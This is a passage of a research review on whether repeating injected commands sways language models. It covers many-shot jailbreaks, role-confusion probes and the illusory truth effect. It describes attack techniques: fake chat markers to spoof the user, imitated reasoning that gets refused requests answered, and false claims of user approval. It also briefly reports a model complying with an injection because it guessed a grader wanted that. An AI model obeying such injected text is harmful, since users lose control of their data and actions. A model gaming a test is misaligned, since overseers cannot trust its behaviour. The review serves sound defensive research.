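Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) give the clearest comparison of new examples with repeated ones in *From Compression to Expansion*. They gave models simple tasks, such as naming the next letter of the alphabet, and lengthened the prompts either with new examples or by repeating the old ones. New examples raised accuracy and made the model's internal states for different tasks easier to tell apart. With repeated examples, both measures stayed about the same. We would expect this if the model treated copies as one source. But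 nothing in the model's training opposed these tasks, so the result may not carry over to a command that the model has learned to resist.

Repeating an example sometimes helps a model learn from it. *VL-ICL Bench* (2024), a set of tests for models that process images as well as text, includes a small experiment on repeating the same example for Qwen-VL-Chat. Repetition was particularly useful when the model had to learn a new name for a kind of object from a single example, perhaps because it strengthened the link between the name and the image. It didn't help consistently in other tasks, such as working out which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stood for. Connecting one phrase with one action, as some injections require, is arguably more like learning a name than working out a rule.

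Duplicates may also improve performance without the model counting them as extra evidence. *Improving Input-label Mapping with Demonstration Replay for In-context Learning* (2023) proposes copying every example except the first to the front of the prompt, so that each example can draw on all the others despite the causal mask. An ideal reader with access to the whole prompt at once would learn nothing from the copies.

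Kim and colleagues got the opposite result to Jiang and colleagues on jailbreaks. In Llama models, hundreds of copies of one example led to harmful answers more consistently than hundreds of different examples did. This is weaker support for the idea that copies add up than it first appears, because harmless examples also worked, and so did meaningless filler text, which is no evidence that an assistant complies with harmful requests. The researchers concluded that the length of the prompt mattered more than its contents. The copies may have worked only by making the prompt longer, which may weaken the effect of safety training.

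One comparison does fit the evidence view. Before instruction tuning, Llama-3.1-8B became more vulnerable after harmful examples and stayed resistant after harmless ones. After tuning, it resisted harmful examples better but became more vulnerable after harmless ones. Safety training seems to have changed how the model responds to long prompts in a way that a lower prior can't explain.

Kim and colleagues also found little benefit from mixing topics, unlike Anil and colleagues. They suggest the difference could arise because they took their examples from public datasets, while the earlier team had a model write new ones.

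### Why a predictable copy is weak evidence

In theory, verbatim copies also probably shouldn't count for much, because evidence shifts the odds between two patterns only if it is more likely under one than the other. Once a page has repeated a line a few times, another copy is likely whether or not the assistant will obey.

Suppose that the chance of obeying is 7% and that the model gives the whole of the next copy a 99% probability. That 99% is an average over the two patterns, weighted by their probabilities. Even if the next copy were certain under the obedient pattern, its probability under the other would have to be at least

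(0.99 − 0.07) / 0.93 ≈ 0.989

The likelihood ratio can then be at most 1 / 0.989, or about 1.01, so this copy could raise the odds by only about 1%, compared with 50% in the worked example. If all seven copies after the first were this predictable, the chance of obeying would still be below 8%.

A second copy is less predictable than later ones because the model has not yet seen the page repeat itself. It could therefore be some evidence, for instance that the author really means the command. Models predict later copies with high confidence, as Mahaut and Franzon found with looping phrases. So if a model's predictions followed Bayes' rule exactly, the copying circuits that make later copies easy to predict would also make them nearly worthless as evidence.

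### How far models depart from Bayes' rule

Actual models don't follow the rule exactly. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials on twelve models to measure how an outside suggestion changes an answer. In one of their examples, a calculator reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, although the right answer is 127. They compared the odds that the model gave the suggested answer with and without the suggestion, and found that

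final log-odds = *w* × prior log-odds + effect of the suggestion

A Bayesian would give the prior a weight of *w* = 1. On arithmetic problems, the models' weights were between 0.20 and 0.65, so they gave their own prior answer too little weight. With *w* = 0.4, an answer's probability would rise from 5% to 24% even before adding the suggestion's own effect. If models treat commands the same way, a single injected command could sway them more than the command's low prior odds suggest.

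Kawada and Kellis also found that several pieces of evidence in sequence had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. This could happen if each new message multiplied the existing log-odds by *w* before adding its own effect. In the boot example with *w* = 0.4, the chance of obeying would then be 32% after one copy, 52% after two and 61% after three. Later copies would add little, because the chance would never go above 66%. This extrapolates from arithmetic answers to commands, and the researchers didn't test verbatim copies of an injection.

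A model may recognise duplicates without discounting them. When Kawada and Kellis asked models to check suggested answers to logic problems, the models correctly rejected many of them, yet adopted 93% to 100% of those same answers when solving the problems. A model could likewise report that eight lines are identical and still respond as if each were separate evidence.

Recent models can weigh dependent evidence accurately when they have the necessary numbers. Shao and colleagues gave four models six reports from two sources and told them how reliable the reports were and how much they depended on one another. When the reports were independent, the answers of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right. The researchers then told the models to count each source only once. Both did so in all 744 cases, but their answers got worse because they ignored useful reports.

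The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 improved with the same instruction when the reports from each source always agreed. It may have been double counting them, though the improvement alone doesn't show whether it had given them too much weight or too little. A web page doesn't include a figure for how much its sentences depend on one another, so a model has to infer this from the text.

### Comparison with measured injections

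The flat results for injections rule out a likelihood ratio close to 1.5 per copy, at least after the third copy. In the peer-review experiment by Zhu and colleagues, 64% of papers received an 8 with three copies of the hidden instruction. If each further copy had multiplied the odds of an 8 by 1.5, nine copies would have raised this to 95%, but the figure was 63%. In *TracLLM*'s test, the same ratio would have raised attack success from 77% with three copies to 98% with ten, but it reached only 79%. Both results fit a model that treats the copies as one source, but they also fit one in which the first few copies have most of the effect.

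Xiong and colleagues found a rise from 10% to as much as 50%, and reaching 50% would require the odds to grow ninefold. If each additional copy had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, that would take between five and six additional copies. The rise itself is uncertain because their sample was probably small.

Repetition can also be evidence against obeying. Honest reviews rarely contain the same command eight times, while spam and scam pages often repeat themselves. If a model has learned this, extra copies could lead it to treat the text as more likely to be an attack, and the likelihood ratio for obeying would fall below 1. At a ratio of 0.9 per copy, eight copies would cut the odds of obeying by more than half. This could explain the fall in attack success in Laya and the higher detection rates that Cloudflare found with 1,000 comments.

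This explanation makes the evidence view hard to test, because the view would then fit attack success that rises, stays flat or falls as copies are added. Researchers would have to estimate the likelihood ratio separately from attack success. For example, they could ask the model how likely it is that a page with one, two or eight copies is an attack, then check whether its answers predict when it obeys. Kawada and Kellis's results suggest that the model's answers may not match its behavior.

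A more direct test would compare eight copies of one demonstration with eight different demonstrations of the same length, all inside a web page or email. If the model counts evidence and recognises duplicates, the varied demonstrations should sway the model more, and the gap should widen as both sets grow. The test would also need filler of the same length as a control.

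## The view that apparent source matters more than repetition

An assistant should open a link when its user asks it to, but not when the request comes from text on a web page. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that language models often miss this difference because they infer who is speaking mainly from how the text sounds, and much less from its role label. A model then gives a command on a web page the same authority as a user's request if it sounds like one. If they are right, an attacker gains more by disguising the source of a command than by repeating it.

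### Role probes

Testing this idea requires a way to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text. A classifier trained on ordinary conversations is unsuitable because it might learn only the style of the text. In those conversations, text with a user label tends to look like questions and requests, while text with a tool label tends to look like data.

Ye and colleagues avoided this problem with "role probes". For each model, they took 250 passages of web text and wrapped each passage in turn in five sets of tags: system, user, assistant, tool, and the model's own step-by-step reasoning. They recorded the model's internal numbers for each token and trained a linear classifier, which takes weighted sums of those numbers, to identify the tag. The words were the same under every tag, so the classifier could learn only how the tags affect the model's internal state. They call the probability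 the classifier gives to the user role "Userness".

They then applied the probes to 200 real conversations in four models. Under the correct tags, the users' messages scored 84% to 100% for Userness. When the researchers put the conversations inside tool tags, as if they had come from a web page, the same messages still scored 76% to 88%, and the probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%. The probes' training data contained no conversations, so style and tags seem to affect the same internal signal, and style seems to affect it more.

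Ye and colleagues also found that text imitating a model's own reasoning could get it to comply with requests it would normally refuse, and that the same argument in a plainer style usually failed.

### Userness and attack success

The researchers next tested whether Userness predicts obedience. They asked gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to summarise web pages while it had access to a file of secrets. Each page contained the same command to send the file to an outside server, presented in one of 212 framings. Some framings attributed the command to the user, some attributed it to a tool, some imitated other models' chat formats, and some gave no source.

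Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest Userness band and 70% in the highest. Framings that named the user made up 24% of all framings but 100% of the top 5% by Userness. Even among framings that declared the same role, the attack succeeded more often when Userness was higher. In the researchers' regression, a rise of 10 percentage points in Userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, which would raise a 10% success rate to about 17%.

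The odds of success were about 114 times higher in the top band of framings than in the bottom one. If the odds of obedience rose in proportion to the number of copies of a command, as the odds of attention do in the softmax formula, an attacker would need about 114 copies to match that. This comparison favors framing because it sets the best framings against the worst, but no experiment on copy counts has found an effect that large.

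### What this implies for duplicates

Ye and colleagues did not vary the number of copies, so the implications for repetition are inferences. A verbatim copy sounds just like the original, so adding copies should make the model more likely to follow a command only if the repetition itself makes the text seem more like a user's request. It might, if the model has learned that people repeat themselves when they insist on something. But people rarely write the same sentence eight times in one message, and web pages often repeat menus, notices and adverts, so repetition could equally make a command seem more like part of the page.

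Repeating an injection may help by adding more text. Ye and colleagues tracked imitated reasoning token by token and found that its resemblance to real reasoning started low and rose as the passage went on. They suggest that a similar build-up could explain why attacks with many examples work. Extra copies of an injection would leave more room for this build-up. However, the plainer imitations never reached the level of real reasoning, so more text may not help if the style is wrong. If length is what helps, a single long request in a user's style should also work about as well as several copies of a short one.

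Repeating an instruction could make an injection less effective if the copies make the text look like a known attack. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist an injection. With role perception, the model identifies the text as tool output and ignores any command in it, however it is worded. With attack memorisation, the model refuses because the command resembles attacks from its training. They argue that current models rely mostly on memorisation, since models with nearly perfect scores on standard tests still fail when attackers adapt.

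A model with reliable role perception should resist one copy and eight copies equally well. A model that relies on memorisation might obey one copy of an unfamiliar command but refuse eight, if heavy repetition is typical of the attacks in its training. This could explain why most models in Cloudflare's test flagged malicious scripts more often when the scripts contained 1,000 reassuring comments. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the comments weren't written to look as if they came from the user.

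If this interpretation is right, a fall in attack success under heavy repetition is not very reassuring. The model may still be treating web text as user requests, and an attacker could avoid that fall by writing the command once.

### Recognising an attack and being swayed by it

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) offers some evidence that recognition and influence are separate. Gupta and Tembey gave 2,000 injections to each of two open models and compared several ways of detecting attacks from the models' internal states. The table shows how often each method ranked an attack as more suspicious than a clean prompt (chance is 50%).

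| Method | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention moving away from the user's task | 95% | 69% | 89% | 64% |
| Role probe | 82% | 63% | 80% | 76% |
| Classifier trained to spot injections | 64% | 90% | 82% | 98% |

The classifier trained to spot injections detected failed attacks better than successful ones. This may be because an obvious injection produces a strong internal sign of an attack and is also easy for the model to reject. If repetition makes an injection more obvious, it could make the injection easier to detect and reject.

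The attention and role measures were better at detecting attacks that succeeded, and attention did best on both models. This is some evidence against the claim that apparent source matters most. But Gupta and Tembey's role probe measured resemblance to system text, not user text, so it did not directly test Userness. They also replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that worked, 53 for Qwen and 234 for Gemma, and the successful and failed attacks may have differed in other ways, such as length or topic.

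### Other cues to the source

In a later paper, *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) agree that models confuse roles but dispute that style is the main reason. They point out that the chat format already contains a reliable cue. The software marks the start of each message with a special token that nobody can type. If an attacker writes out the marker's name, the model receives ordinary tokens instead. A model could therefore identify every role correctly by finding the last real marker and reading the role after it.

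Edelman and colleagues asked models whether a snippet came from a tool, to see which cues the models use. In one test, the style of the text was misleading but there were no fake markers. In the second, random web text appeared between fake markers. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong in the first test but failed the second, while GPT-5.4 made more mistakes in the first. Models seem to give different weight to style and structure.

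Injections that faked both were very effective. Edelman and colleagues compared how often six commercial models carried out a task when an injection requested it and when the real user did. The rate for injections was 63% to 104% of the rate for users. The attacker had an unusual advantage because the test software inserted the injected text unchanged, whereas many real applications would alter some of its characters.

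In an informal follow-up to Ye and colleagues' work, Dave Fisher, who runs a one-person alignment company, tested 42 models with about 5,000 injections. Claude Opus 5 followed a command in a tool result in none of six trials, but followed the same command in all six when it arrived as a real user message. When fake markers surrounded the command in the tool result, the model followed it in up to 83% of trials, while the same wording without the markers never worked. Six trials per condition is very few, but the result fits Edelman and colleagues' finding that structure matters, and plain copies of a sentence would not add such structure.

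Some of Fisher's other results are hard to explain by apparent source. Across 16 models, a calmly worded instruction to include a certain string in the answer worked 89% of the time, but an equally calm one to replace the whole answer with that string worked 34%. Both arrived in a tool result without fake markers. The models seem to have been more likely to follow an injection if they could still answer the user.

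One version of Qwen3.5 also identified the text as a prompt injection in 62 of 86 trials, but complied in 39 of those. A model that had mistaken the command for a user's request wouldn't have labelled it an injection. Fisher attributes this compliance to the model guessing that it was in a test and that the grader wanted it to comply. This is plausible because the string was an obvious test phrase.

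The true role of a message also has some effect. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models conflicting instructions and varied how each instruction arrived. When a user message conflicted with a tool result, models in the Qwen 3.5 family sided with the user in 60% to 79% of the replies that followed one of the two. The researchers balanced the wording and order, so a model that ignored the source would have sided with the user close to 50% of the time. The tool result also carried a line of text naming the tool, so the role tag may not account for the whole effect.

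Order often mattered more. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. When the instructions were in separate messages, that fell to between 23% and 63%. An experiment that adds copies of an injection may also change which instruction comes first, or whether the competing instructions share a message.

Laddha and colleagues also found that the number of sources making a request can matter. When a larger group of sources asked for one thing and a smaller group asked for another, models followed the larger group 66% to 75% of the time. These rates were within 7 percentage points of a forecast that added up the strengths of the separate sources. But each request came with its own source label, unlike eight copies of an instruction on one web page.

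### How far the probe evidence goes

Ye and colleagues probed only four models, with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may track roles better. They measured the rise from 2% to 70% in only one of the four, using a single command. Linear probes also detect only information that a weighted sum can pick out. Edelman and colleagues found that probes trained on single messages were inconsistent, and that training them on made-up conversations of random tokens worked much better.

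A more serious gap is that none of these experiments changed Userness directly. Ye and colleagues changed the framing of a command, then measured both Userness and obedience. A framing that names the user might also make the command clearer or more prominent, and that could be why it works. Separating these explanations would require changing Userness inside the model while keeping the text the same.

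*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows why a signal that predicts a model's behavior may not cause it. The study tested Llama-3.1-8B on conflicts between system and user instructions, such as whether to answer in bullet points or a numbered list. Just before the model answered, a linear probe could predict which instruction would win with up to 97% accuracy. The researchers then tried to make the model follow the system instruction by adding different patterns to its internal state. The pattern that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance only from 13% to 16%, while an average of four patterns, one from each type of conflict, raised it to 53%. An internal signal can evidently control which instruction wins, but the most accurate probe doesn't necessarily find it. A similar experiment on injected commands would be a much stronger test of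 role confusion.

### Combining apparent source with attention

Apparent source and attention may be part of the same explanation, since a model has to attend to the cues that indicate a source. Edelman and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on artificial conversations and examined its attention. At first, the model attended mostly to nearby message content to identify the role. After training on attacks with misleading content, it attended to the latest role word instead, but didn't distinguish real markers from fake ones.

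They also described mathematically how a two-layer model could infer a role from content. Each token *x* gets a score,

ℓ(*x*) = log [*D*ᵤ(*x*) / *D*ₜ(*x*)]

where *D*ᵤ(*x*) is the token's probability in user messages and *D*ₜ(*x*) its probability in tool results. A positive score favours the user role. An attention head averages the scores by attention weight, and the model chooses the user role if the average is positive.

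Edelman and colleagues didn't apply this to repeated injections, but the extension is simple. Suppose the injected text has an average score of *u*, the rest of the page has an average of *t*, and the injection gets a share *P* of the attention. The overall score is then

*Pu* + (1 − *P*)*t*

If the injection sounds like a user, with *u* = 1, and the page sounds like a tool result, with *t* = −0.5, the score becomes positive once the injection has more than a third of the attention. If one copy gets 10%, a fifth copy would make the score positive by raising the joint share to 36%. But if the injection sounds even slightly more like a tool result than a user, with *u* = −0.1, the score stays negative however many copies there are, because repetition can pull the average towards the injection's own score but never past it.

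This could explain why about half of the failed injections in *IterInject* still failed when Chen and colleagues greatly increased the attention on them. However, this explanation is only a sketch. In Edelman and colleagues' construction, attention to content depends only on distance, so copies far from the start of the answer would have little effect. The construction also has no way to recognise an attack.

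The combined account predicts that repeating a command will help if it already sounds like a user's request but doesn't yet get enough attention, and will do little if it sounds like part of a web page. A researcher could test this by giving a model one or eight copies of the same command, with and without a framing that names the user, and measuring attention and Userness.

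## Repetition and belief in people and in models

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, even if they were given no reason to believe it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Language models learn from human writing, so they may have acquired a similar tendency. If so, repeating a claim on a web page might make a model more likely to accept it.

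### Repeated statements and perceived truth

*Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977) reported the first experiment on the effect. In three sessions held two weeks apart, students judged 60 plausible claims, giving their confidence that each one was right or wrong. Few of them were likely to know the answers. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a later paper on repeated opinions, gives as an example the false statement that divorce is found only in technically advanced societies. Some statements appeared in every session and others only once. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, both true and false, and did not change for the rest.

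*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) combined 51 studies of the effect. On average, a statement's rating rose by 0.39 standard deviations between the first encounter and the second, and repeated statements outscored new ones in the same session by 0.53. Both averages are reported in a newer meta-analysis of 182 studies and 31,184 people, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026). Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and after correcting for this, Ye, Attali and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.37. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a repeated statement would then outscore a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition did nothing.

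Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repeating a statement raised its truth ratings even when it contradicted what participants knew. Psychologists had assumed that repeating "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth", for example, would persuade nobody who knew better. One of the experiments used 176 statements, half of them common knowledge and half obscure, and showed half of the statements twice, according to *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models*, a statistics paper that reanalysed the data. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports a similar result for a contested subject. A higher rating isn't necessarily a firm belief, since someone can move from "probably false" to "perhaps" and still not act on the claim.

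### How belief grows with more exposures

Most experiments have shown people each statement no more than three times. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed trivia statements up to nine times to 51 people in one experiment and up to 27 times to 57 people in another. Participants rated how interesting they found each statement every time it appeared. A week later, they rated the truth of those statements and of new ones on a scale from 1 to 6.

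| Earlier exposures | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

The first exposure raised ratings the most, accounting for half of the total rise in the second experiment. Beyond nine exposures, no difference was statistically significant. Hassan and Barber describe the growth as logarithmic, meaning that each exposure adds less than the one before, but the ratings may flatten even faster than that. A logarithmic curve of the kind they used, drawn through the ratings for no exposures and for 27, would rise by about 0.38 points between nine and 27 exposures, compared with the measured rise of 0.09.

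An attacker gets the largest gain from the first copy, and each additional copy adds less. Going from one exposure to nine raised ratings by about half a point. This leveling off resembles some results for injected instructions, such as the peer-review experiment in which three copies worked as well as nine. But attention shares and many other quantities also level off, so the similar shape is not evidence of a shared cause.

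The effect of repetition on belief fades slowly. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) had people sort 64 statements by topic, then rate the truth of some immediately and of others after a day, a week and a month. Across 567 people, repeated statements averaged 4.52 on a seven-point scale and new ones 4.14. The gap shrank as the delay grew but remained after a month.

### Why repetition makes a claim seem true

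The leading explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in a statement. A statement is easier to read the second time, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. This habit is often sensible. As *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* points out, people tend to seek out trustworthy company and reliable news, so a claim they have met before is more likely to be true than one they haven't. Advertisers can exploit the habit by repeating a misleading claim.

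If fluency is the cause, other ways of making a statement easier to process should also make it seem truer. Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which an easy-to-read font or easily understood speech had this effect. However, *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* reports mixed results from changing the visual contrast of the text, while the effect of repetition is very robust. Fluency may therefore be only part of the explanation.

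Some psychologists put more weight on recognition, in which a person thinks "I've read that somewhere" and takes this as support. Others suggest source dissociation, in which people remember a claim but forget where they met it, and then credit it to a better source. This account predicts that the effect grows as memory of the source fades, but Henderson and colleagues found that it shrank instead. They didn't design their study to separate the explanations, but the result makes forgetting the source an unlikely main cause.

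Referential theory holds that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the ideas in a statement, so that they seem to belong together. It predicts that repeating a statement in different words should also increase belief, if the meaning stays the same. In the analysis by Ye, Attali and colleagues, the effect was 0.63 for rewordings and 0.36 for verbatim repetition. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and only 16 of the 366 measurements involved rewordings, but there is no sign that the effect depends on people seeing the exact words again. Fluency can also explain this, since a familiar idea is easier to process even in new words.

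### When repetition makes people suspicious

Repetition can also work against the speaker. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The interview stated one, three, five or seven times that microcredit had reduced poverty in emerging nations. Repetition seemed to make the claim more believable, but it also made readers see an attempt to persuade them, trust the speaker less and rate the claim as less true. Koch and Zerback used a statistical model to separate these opposing effects, so the evidence for each is less direct than a simple comparison of ratings.

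This is a better parallel for a web injection than a list of trivia, because one interested party repeats one message within one document. Hassan and Barber saw no decline in belief even after 27 exposures, possibly because their trivia had no obvious persuader behind it.

A meta-analysis that Hassan and Barber cite found that attitudes improved over about ten exposures to an advertisement and then worsened. Another, on the mere exposure effect (the tendency to like something more after repeated contact with it), found that liking rose for about 62 exposures before it declined. How many repetitions it takes before the effect reverses evidently depends a good deal on what people are judging and whether they suspect a motive.

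A specific reason for doubt can reverse the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues found that when experimenters gave people cues that a statement was false, such as feedback or a sign that the source was unreliable, repeated statements seemed on average 0.18 standard deviations less true than new ones. A general warning that some statements might be false made no reliable difference. The task people did when they first encountered the statements mattered more. The effect was 0.10 when they had to judge truth from the start and 0.42 when they did something unrelated, such as rating interest.

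### Testing for the effect in a language model

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, gave the same test to 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants. Each simulated participant was a separate run of text-davinci-003, a since-retired OpenAI model, with a different selection from 100 statements. Every participant rated 32 statements, then a second set of 32, half of them repeated from the first.

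The model kept no memory between prompts, so the researchers began the second prompt with a list of the first-round statements and the model's ratings of them. The first round could affect the second only through that list.

Participants rated some statements for truth and, as controls, others for interest, importance or sentiment (how sad or cheerful the statement was). If earlier exposure raised all four kinds of rating, the likely cause would be a general preference for familiar text, as in the mere exposure effect, or a habit of giving familiar text higher numbers. A rise in truth ratings alone would suggest the illusory truth effect.

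Earlier exposure to a statement raised its truth rating in both people and the model, but did not significantly change any of the other ratings. For a statement in the middle of the six-point scale, the truth rating rose by 0.26 points in people and 0.54 in the model. In both, the rise was smaller for statements that already seemed true.

Neither people nor the model showed a rise in truth ratings for repeated statements when the first round had also asked about truth. People may have drawn on what they knew or tried to be consistent. The model could simply copy its earlier truth rating, which was in the prompt. The model's judgements of some statements also differed greatly from people's. It gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 6.0, the maximum, while people gave it 2.0. Repetition can evidently affect people and a model in similar ways even when they judge the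 statements themselves quite differently.

### Four models and four patterns

In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) used the same 100 statements to test four newer but small models. They told each model to act as a social media user and showed it five feeds of four posts. One statement appeared in all five feeds, at a random place in each, and the other 15 posts appeared once. The model could comment on a post, reshare it or ignore it. Then, in the same conversation, it rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment.

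The researchers ran this with ten different sets of filler posts for each statement and repeated every run three times. They also tested three of the models at both a low and a high temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. This produced 336,000 ratings. The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than new ones.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
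|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

All the differences are statistically significant except those for truth and importance in GPT-5-nano. Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than any others. They attribute Qwen's pattern to mere exposure, because all its ratings rose and importance rose most. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell. Repetition had no detectable effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings and lowered its interest ratings, which the researchers suggest may reflect mild scepticism or habituation.

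The difference between Gemma and Qwen is less clear than those labels imply. Repetition raised only truth ratings in text-davinci-003, but in Gemma it also raised importance and sentiment ratings substantially. Bouleimen and colleagues separately estimated the rise for a statement that the model would rate 4, the midpoint, when new. From that starting point, Gemma's truth and importance ratings rose by about the same amount, with increases of 0.87 and 0.88 at the high temperature and 0.92 and 0.82 at the low one.

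The gap in the table seems to come largely from different starting ratings. Gemma rated new statements at an estimated 4.5 for importance and 3.8 for truth, and high ratings rose less than low ones. Familiarity may therefore raise Gemma's ratings in general, and truth ratings somewhat more, without having a separate effect on truth.

The number of ratings also overstates the amount of evidence. Models gave nearly identical answers when the researchers repeated a run, even at the high temperature, so the three repeats added very little evidence. The choice of filler posts accounted for 25% of the variation in ratings and the choice of statement for 24%. Repetition, the type of rating and the model together explained only 6.4%.

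The model's own reactions also stayed in the conversation. If it had reshared a post five times or written approving comments under it, a high truth rating could reflect consistency with those reactions. A version of the experiment where the model only read the posts would remove this possibility.

For prompt injection, the more serious limitation is the choice of comparison. Bouleimen and colleagues compared five earlier appearances with none, and Griffin and colleagues compared statements from the first round with new ones, so neither study shows whether five copies have more effect than one. The feeds would have allowed that test, because each contained filler posts that the model had seen only once, but the researchers didn't ask the model to rate them.

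### How far the analogy goes

Similar ratings don't show that people and models arrive at them in the same way. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied other human-like biases, such as a preference for the first option in a list. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B all chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time. The researchers also compared the internal patterns associated with the biases and found almost no similarity between models, with an average of 0.01 on a scale where 1 means identical. These results leave open whether the models share a mechanism, because separately trained networks don't share a coordinate system, and the measure could be near zero even if the mechanisms were alike.

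Predictability is probably the closest equivalent to fluency in a language model. A repeated sentence is easier to predict, partly because induction heads match it to the earlier copy. If true statements recur more often than false ones in the training text, a model could have learned to treat repetition as a sign of truth, much as people may learn to from experience. None of these studies measured predictability. A researcher could test the idea by disabling induction heads and checking whether the rise in truth ratings disappears, or by making a statement more predictable without repeating it and checking whether its truth rating still rises.

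People and models differ more clearly in how long the effect lasts. People who see a statement today may still rate it higher next month. In both model studies, the whole effect occurred within a single input, and a new conversation would start without it. Griffin and colleagues rejected a design with two unconnected prompts for this reason. They also considered further training on the statements, but thought this was more like learning facts at school.

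Labelling a source as unreliable may help people only if they remember the label. A model cannot forget a source in the way that people do, because every earlier copy remains in its input along with any label. However, the experiments on role confusion show that models can still give the label too little weight.

The analogy fits best when an injection contains a claim, as Cloudflare's reassuring comments in malicious code do. At the highest comment count, detection rose in most of the models, whereas it should have fallen as comments accumulated if repetition made the claims more credible. Those models resemble Koch and Zerback's suspicious readers more than the people who rated trivia. But as with GPT-5-nano's ratings, the outcome alone doesn't show that anything like suspicion was involved.

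### From believing to complying

Most injections are commands, such as "send the reader to this shop", which are neither true nor false. Even in people, the illusory truth effect may depend on the repeated text asserting something. Ye, Attali and colleagues note that repetition did not reliably raise belief in headlines phrased as questions.

Repetition could still indirectly make a model more likely to follow a command, by making the claims that come with it more believable. If an injection repeats that the user has already approved a payment, and the model comes to treat this as true, the model has more reason to make the payment. Repeating a false statement about the user's wishes would then be more effective than repeating a bare order.

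Some studies measure people's willingness to share statements, which is closer to action than rating their truth. Bouleimen and colleagues cite a study by Vellani and colleagues in which people were more willing to share statements they had encountered before, apparently because the statements seemed more accurate. Henderson and colleagues mention evidence that repeatedly reading misinformation may make sharing it feel less unethical, even when it is plainly false. Repetition might therefore weaken an objection to an act without making any claim more credible, which is closer to what an attacker needs from a model trained to refuse. But the people in these studies decide for themselves whether to share, without orders to do so or conflicting instructions from an employer or user.

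Advertising is a closer parallel in one respect, since advertisers want people to act. But the decline after about ten exposures is in attitudes toward the advertisement or product, and people can still buy from an advertiser who irritates them. Similarly, a model can recognize an injection and still obey it, so recognition and obedience have to be measured separately.

A model may also believe a text about as much as people do but be more willing to act on it. In a second study, Griffin and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 a mock news article about falling purchasing power and compared its answers with those of 7,286 people in an earlier experiment. On a seven-point scale, agreement with the article was similar, at 5.28 for the model and 5.11 for people. Willingness to act on it, for example by sharing it, was 5.74 for the model and 3.81 for people. The article appeared only once, so the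 study did not test repetition, and the model only stated what it would do. Still, a truth rating that matches people's is a poor guide even to a model's stated willingness to act.

An experiment on injections could measure both belief and compliance. An assistant would read a page containing either a claim that the user has approved an action or an order to take that action. The claim or order would appear once or eight times, with filler to keep the pages the same length. The researcher would record whether the assistant acts and, in separate runs, ask it how likely it is that the user approved. If repetition works through belief, repeating the claim should raise both this rating and how often the assistant acts, while repeating the order should have a much smaller effect. If repeating the order increases action just as much and the rating doesn't change, illusory truth is probably the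 wrong explanation for the attack.

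## Whether exact repetition or independent agreement persuades a model

Four hikers who separately recommend a boot shop give a reader four pieces of evidence, but if the shop's owner pastes one recommendation into four reviews, the reader has only one. Which case should sway a model more depends on why repetition might work. Literal copying circuits respond to exact words, so they give the pasted text more influence. Sound inference gives weight to a second source and almost none to a second copy. The recommendation's share of the model's attention could grow in either case, because any text with high attention scores adds to it.

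Nobody appears to have made this comparison with injected commands. The best measurements come from factual questions where a model has to choose an answer from passages that disagree. This situation is common because many assistants search for documents and then answer from whatever they find.

### A second copy or a second source

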